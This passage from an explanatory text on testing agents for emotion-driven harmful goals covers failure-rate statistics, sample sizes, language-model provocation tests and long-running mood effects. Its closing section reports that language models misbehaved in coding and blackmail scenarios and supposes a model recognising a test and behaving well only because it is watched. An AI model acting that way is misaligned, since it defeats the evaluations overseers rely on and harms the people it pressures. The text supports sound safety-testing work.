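The difference is 3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one such test to another, is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300 + 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.0127

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Anger probably increases harmful goals, but the increase could be small or large. Removing the anger would not make the robot safe, because the robot without anger also formed three harmful goals, which something else in the design must be creating.

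An average over all runs can hide a high rate of harmful goals in one condition. Suppose 300 runs with anger produced 12 harmful goals, a rate of 4 per cent. If all 12 came from the 30 runs that used a false report, the rate in those runs is 40 per cent. The tester should report the rate for each condition separately.

If an agent forms no harmful goals in 300 test runs, its true rate of forming them could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A robot that people block 40 times a day would then form about two harmful goals every five days. In general, after *n* clean runs, the highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or three weeks on one simulator at a minute per run.

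Small increases in the rate of harmful goals are also hard to detect. A tester needs about 2,300 runs of each version of the agent to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that anger raises the rate from 1 to 2 per cent. Several of Scheutz's experiments used 40 runs, which can be enough to show that one population survives much better than another. But if none of the 40 runs produces a harmful goal, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent.

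These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that nobody has repaired the robot in response to them. If the designer fixes the rule behind each of the 12 failures and repeats the same 300 runs, zero failures may only mean that the robot now handles those cases. The tester should keep some scenarios secret from the designer and use them once, at the end.

### Applying the tests to language models

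Provocation tests work on language models too. The blocked goal could be a programming task that can't be solved honestly, and a planted message could truthfully or falsely blame a colleague for deleting the files. Jhaveri and colleagues' experiments on Gemma already use much of this design, including neutral conversations for comparison. Without that comparison, a reader might have attributed all of the model's misbehaviour to frustration.

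The table shows which measures a tester can keep and which need a substitute.

| Measure | Agent with written rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | Count them | Count them, using many differently worded prompts |
| Version without the emotion | Switch the emotion off | Steer against its vector and compare with a random vector |
| Goals formed | Read the list of goals | Infer them from reasoning and repeated steps towards the same end |
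| Intensity | Read the stored number | Measure the vector, which may represent someone else's emotion |
| Computation saved | Count the plans evaluated | Compare the length of the reasoning |

Harmful actions are the most reliable measure to reuse because the tester doesn't have to interpret the model's internal state. 300 answers to one prompt mainly show how the model responds to that prompt. Thirty prompts with ten answers each would show more about how it behaves when the wording changes. Answers to the same prompt would still resemble one another, so the tester has to treat them as 30 groups, which usually widens the confidence interval.

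Reading the record of goals works least well with a model. A model may write down its aim before it acts, but the coding experiments showed that it can reason calmly and still behave badly. The tester can instead remove the original reason for an action and see whether the model still pursues it. This takes more runs than reading a list of goals and gives a less certain answer.

Switching an emotion off is also less precise in a model than in a robot, because subtracting a vector can affect how the model recognises people's emotions. The tester should therefore check that the steered model can still recognise them.

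### What the tests miss

No tester can cover every environment. If five features of a hospital, such as crowding and lighting, can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 307,200 runs and still miss any feature the tester hadn't thought of. The hunger experiments show that an apparently minor change, such as whether agents can reproduce, can reverse a result. The robot needs new tests before it moves from a hospital where it has passed to one with narrower corridors.

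Short tests can miss emotions that build up. In Scheutz's model of mood, each failure raises negative affect by a fraction of the remaining distance to its maximum, and the mood then fades slowly. Suppose the delivery robot's anger works this way. Each blockage raises it by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and 5 per cent of it fades before the next blockage. In the earlier example, pushing became an option when the anger reached 0.5. The anger would be only 0.37 after five blockages and would not reach 0.5 until the ninth, so a test that stopped after five would not show the robot considering a push.

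The mood can also carry over from one activity to another. Scheutz describes a robot that asks for directions in a place too noisy for it to understand the answers. After 20 failures and 100 cycles of decay, it still gave up on asking sooner. He points out that failures at unrelated tasks would add to the same mood. A faulty charger could therefore leave a delivery robot angry at the start of its afternoon, so some tests should last a simulated week and include failures that don't involve people.

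An agent may also behave differently in a test than in use, even with no intention to deceive. If the robot identifies people partly by body heat, it may classify a padded dummy as an obstacle, and so never blame it or become angry. Before counting the run as safe, the tester should check the log to confirm that the robot classified the dummy as a person and became angry.

A language model could respond to subtler signs that it is being tested. The blackmail scenario was so conveniently arranged that a capable model might recognise it as a test and behave well because it expects to be watched. Recorded sessions from real work are harder to recognise as tests, especially if the tester changes only the last few steps, but they contain only situations that have already occurred.

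For these reasons, testing should continue through the first weeks of use, with low speed limits, few permissions and the same log of emotions, goals and actions. If the robot formed no harmful goals in 30,000 simulated runs but forms two in its first 500 real blockages, something is missing from the simulation, and the hospital should take the robot out of service until someone finds out what.
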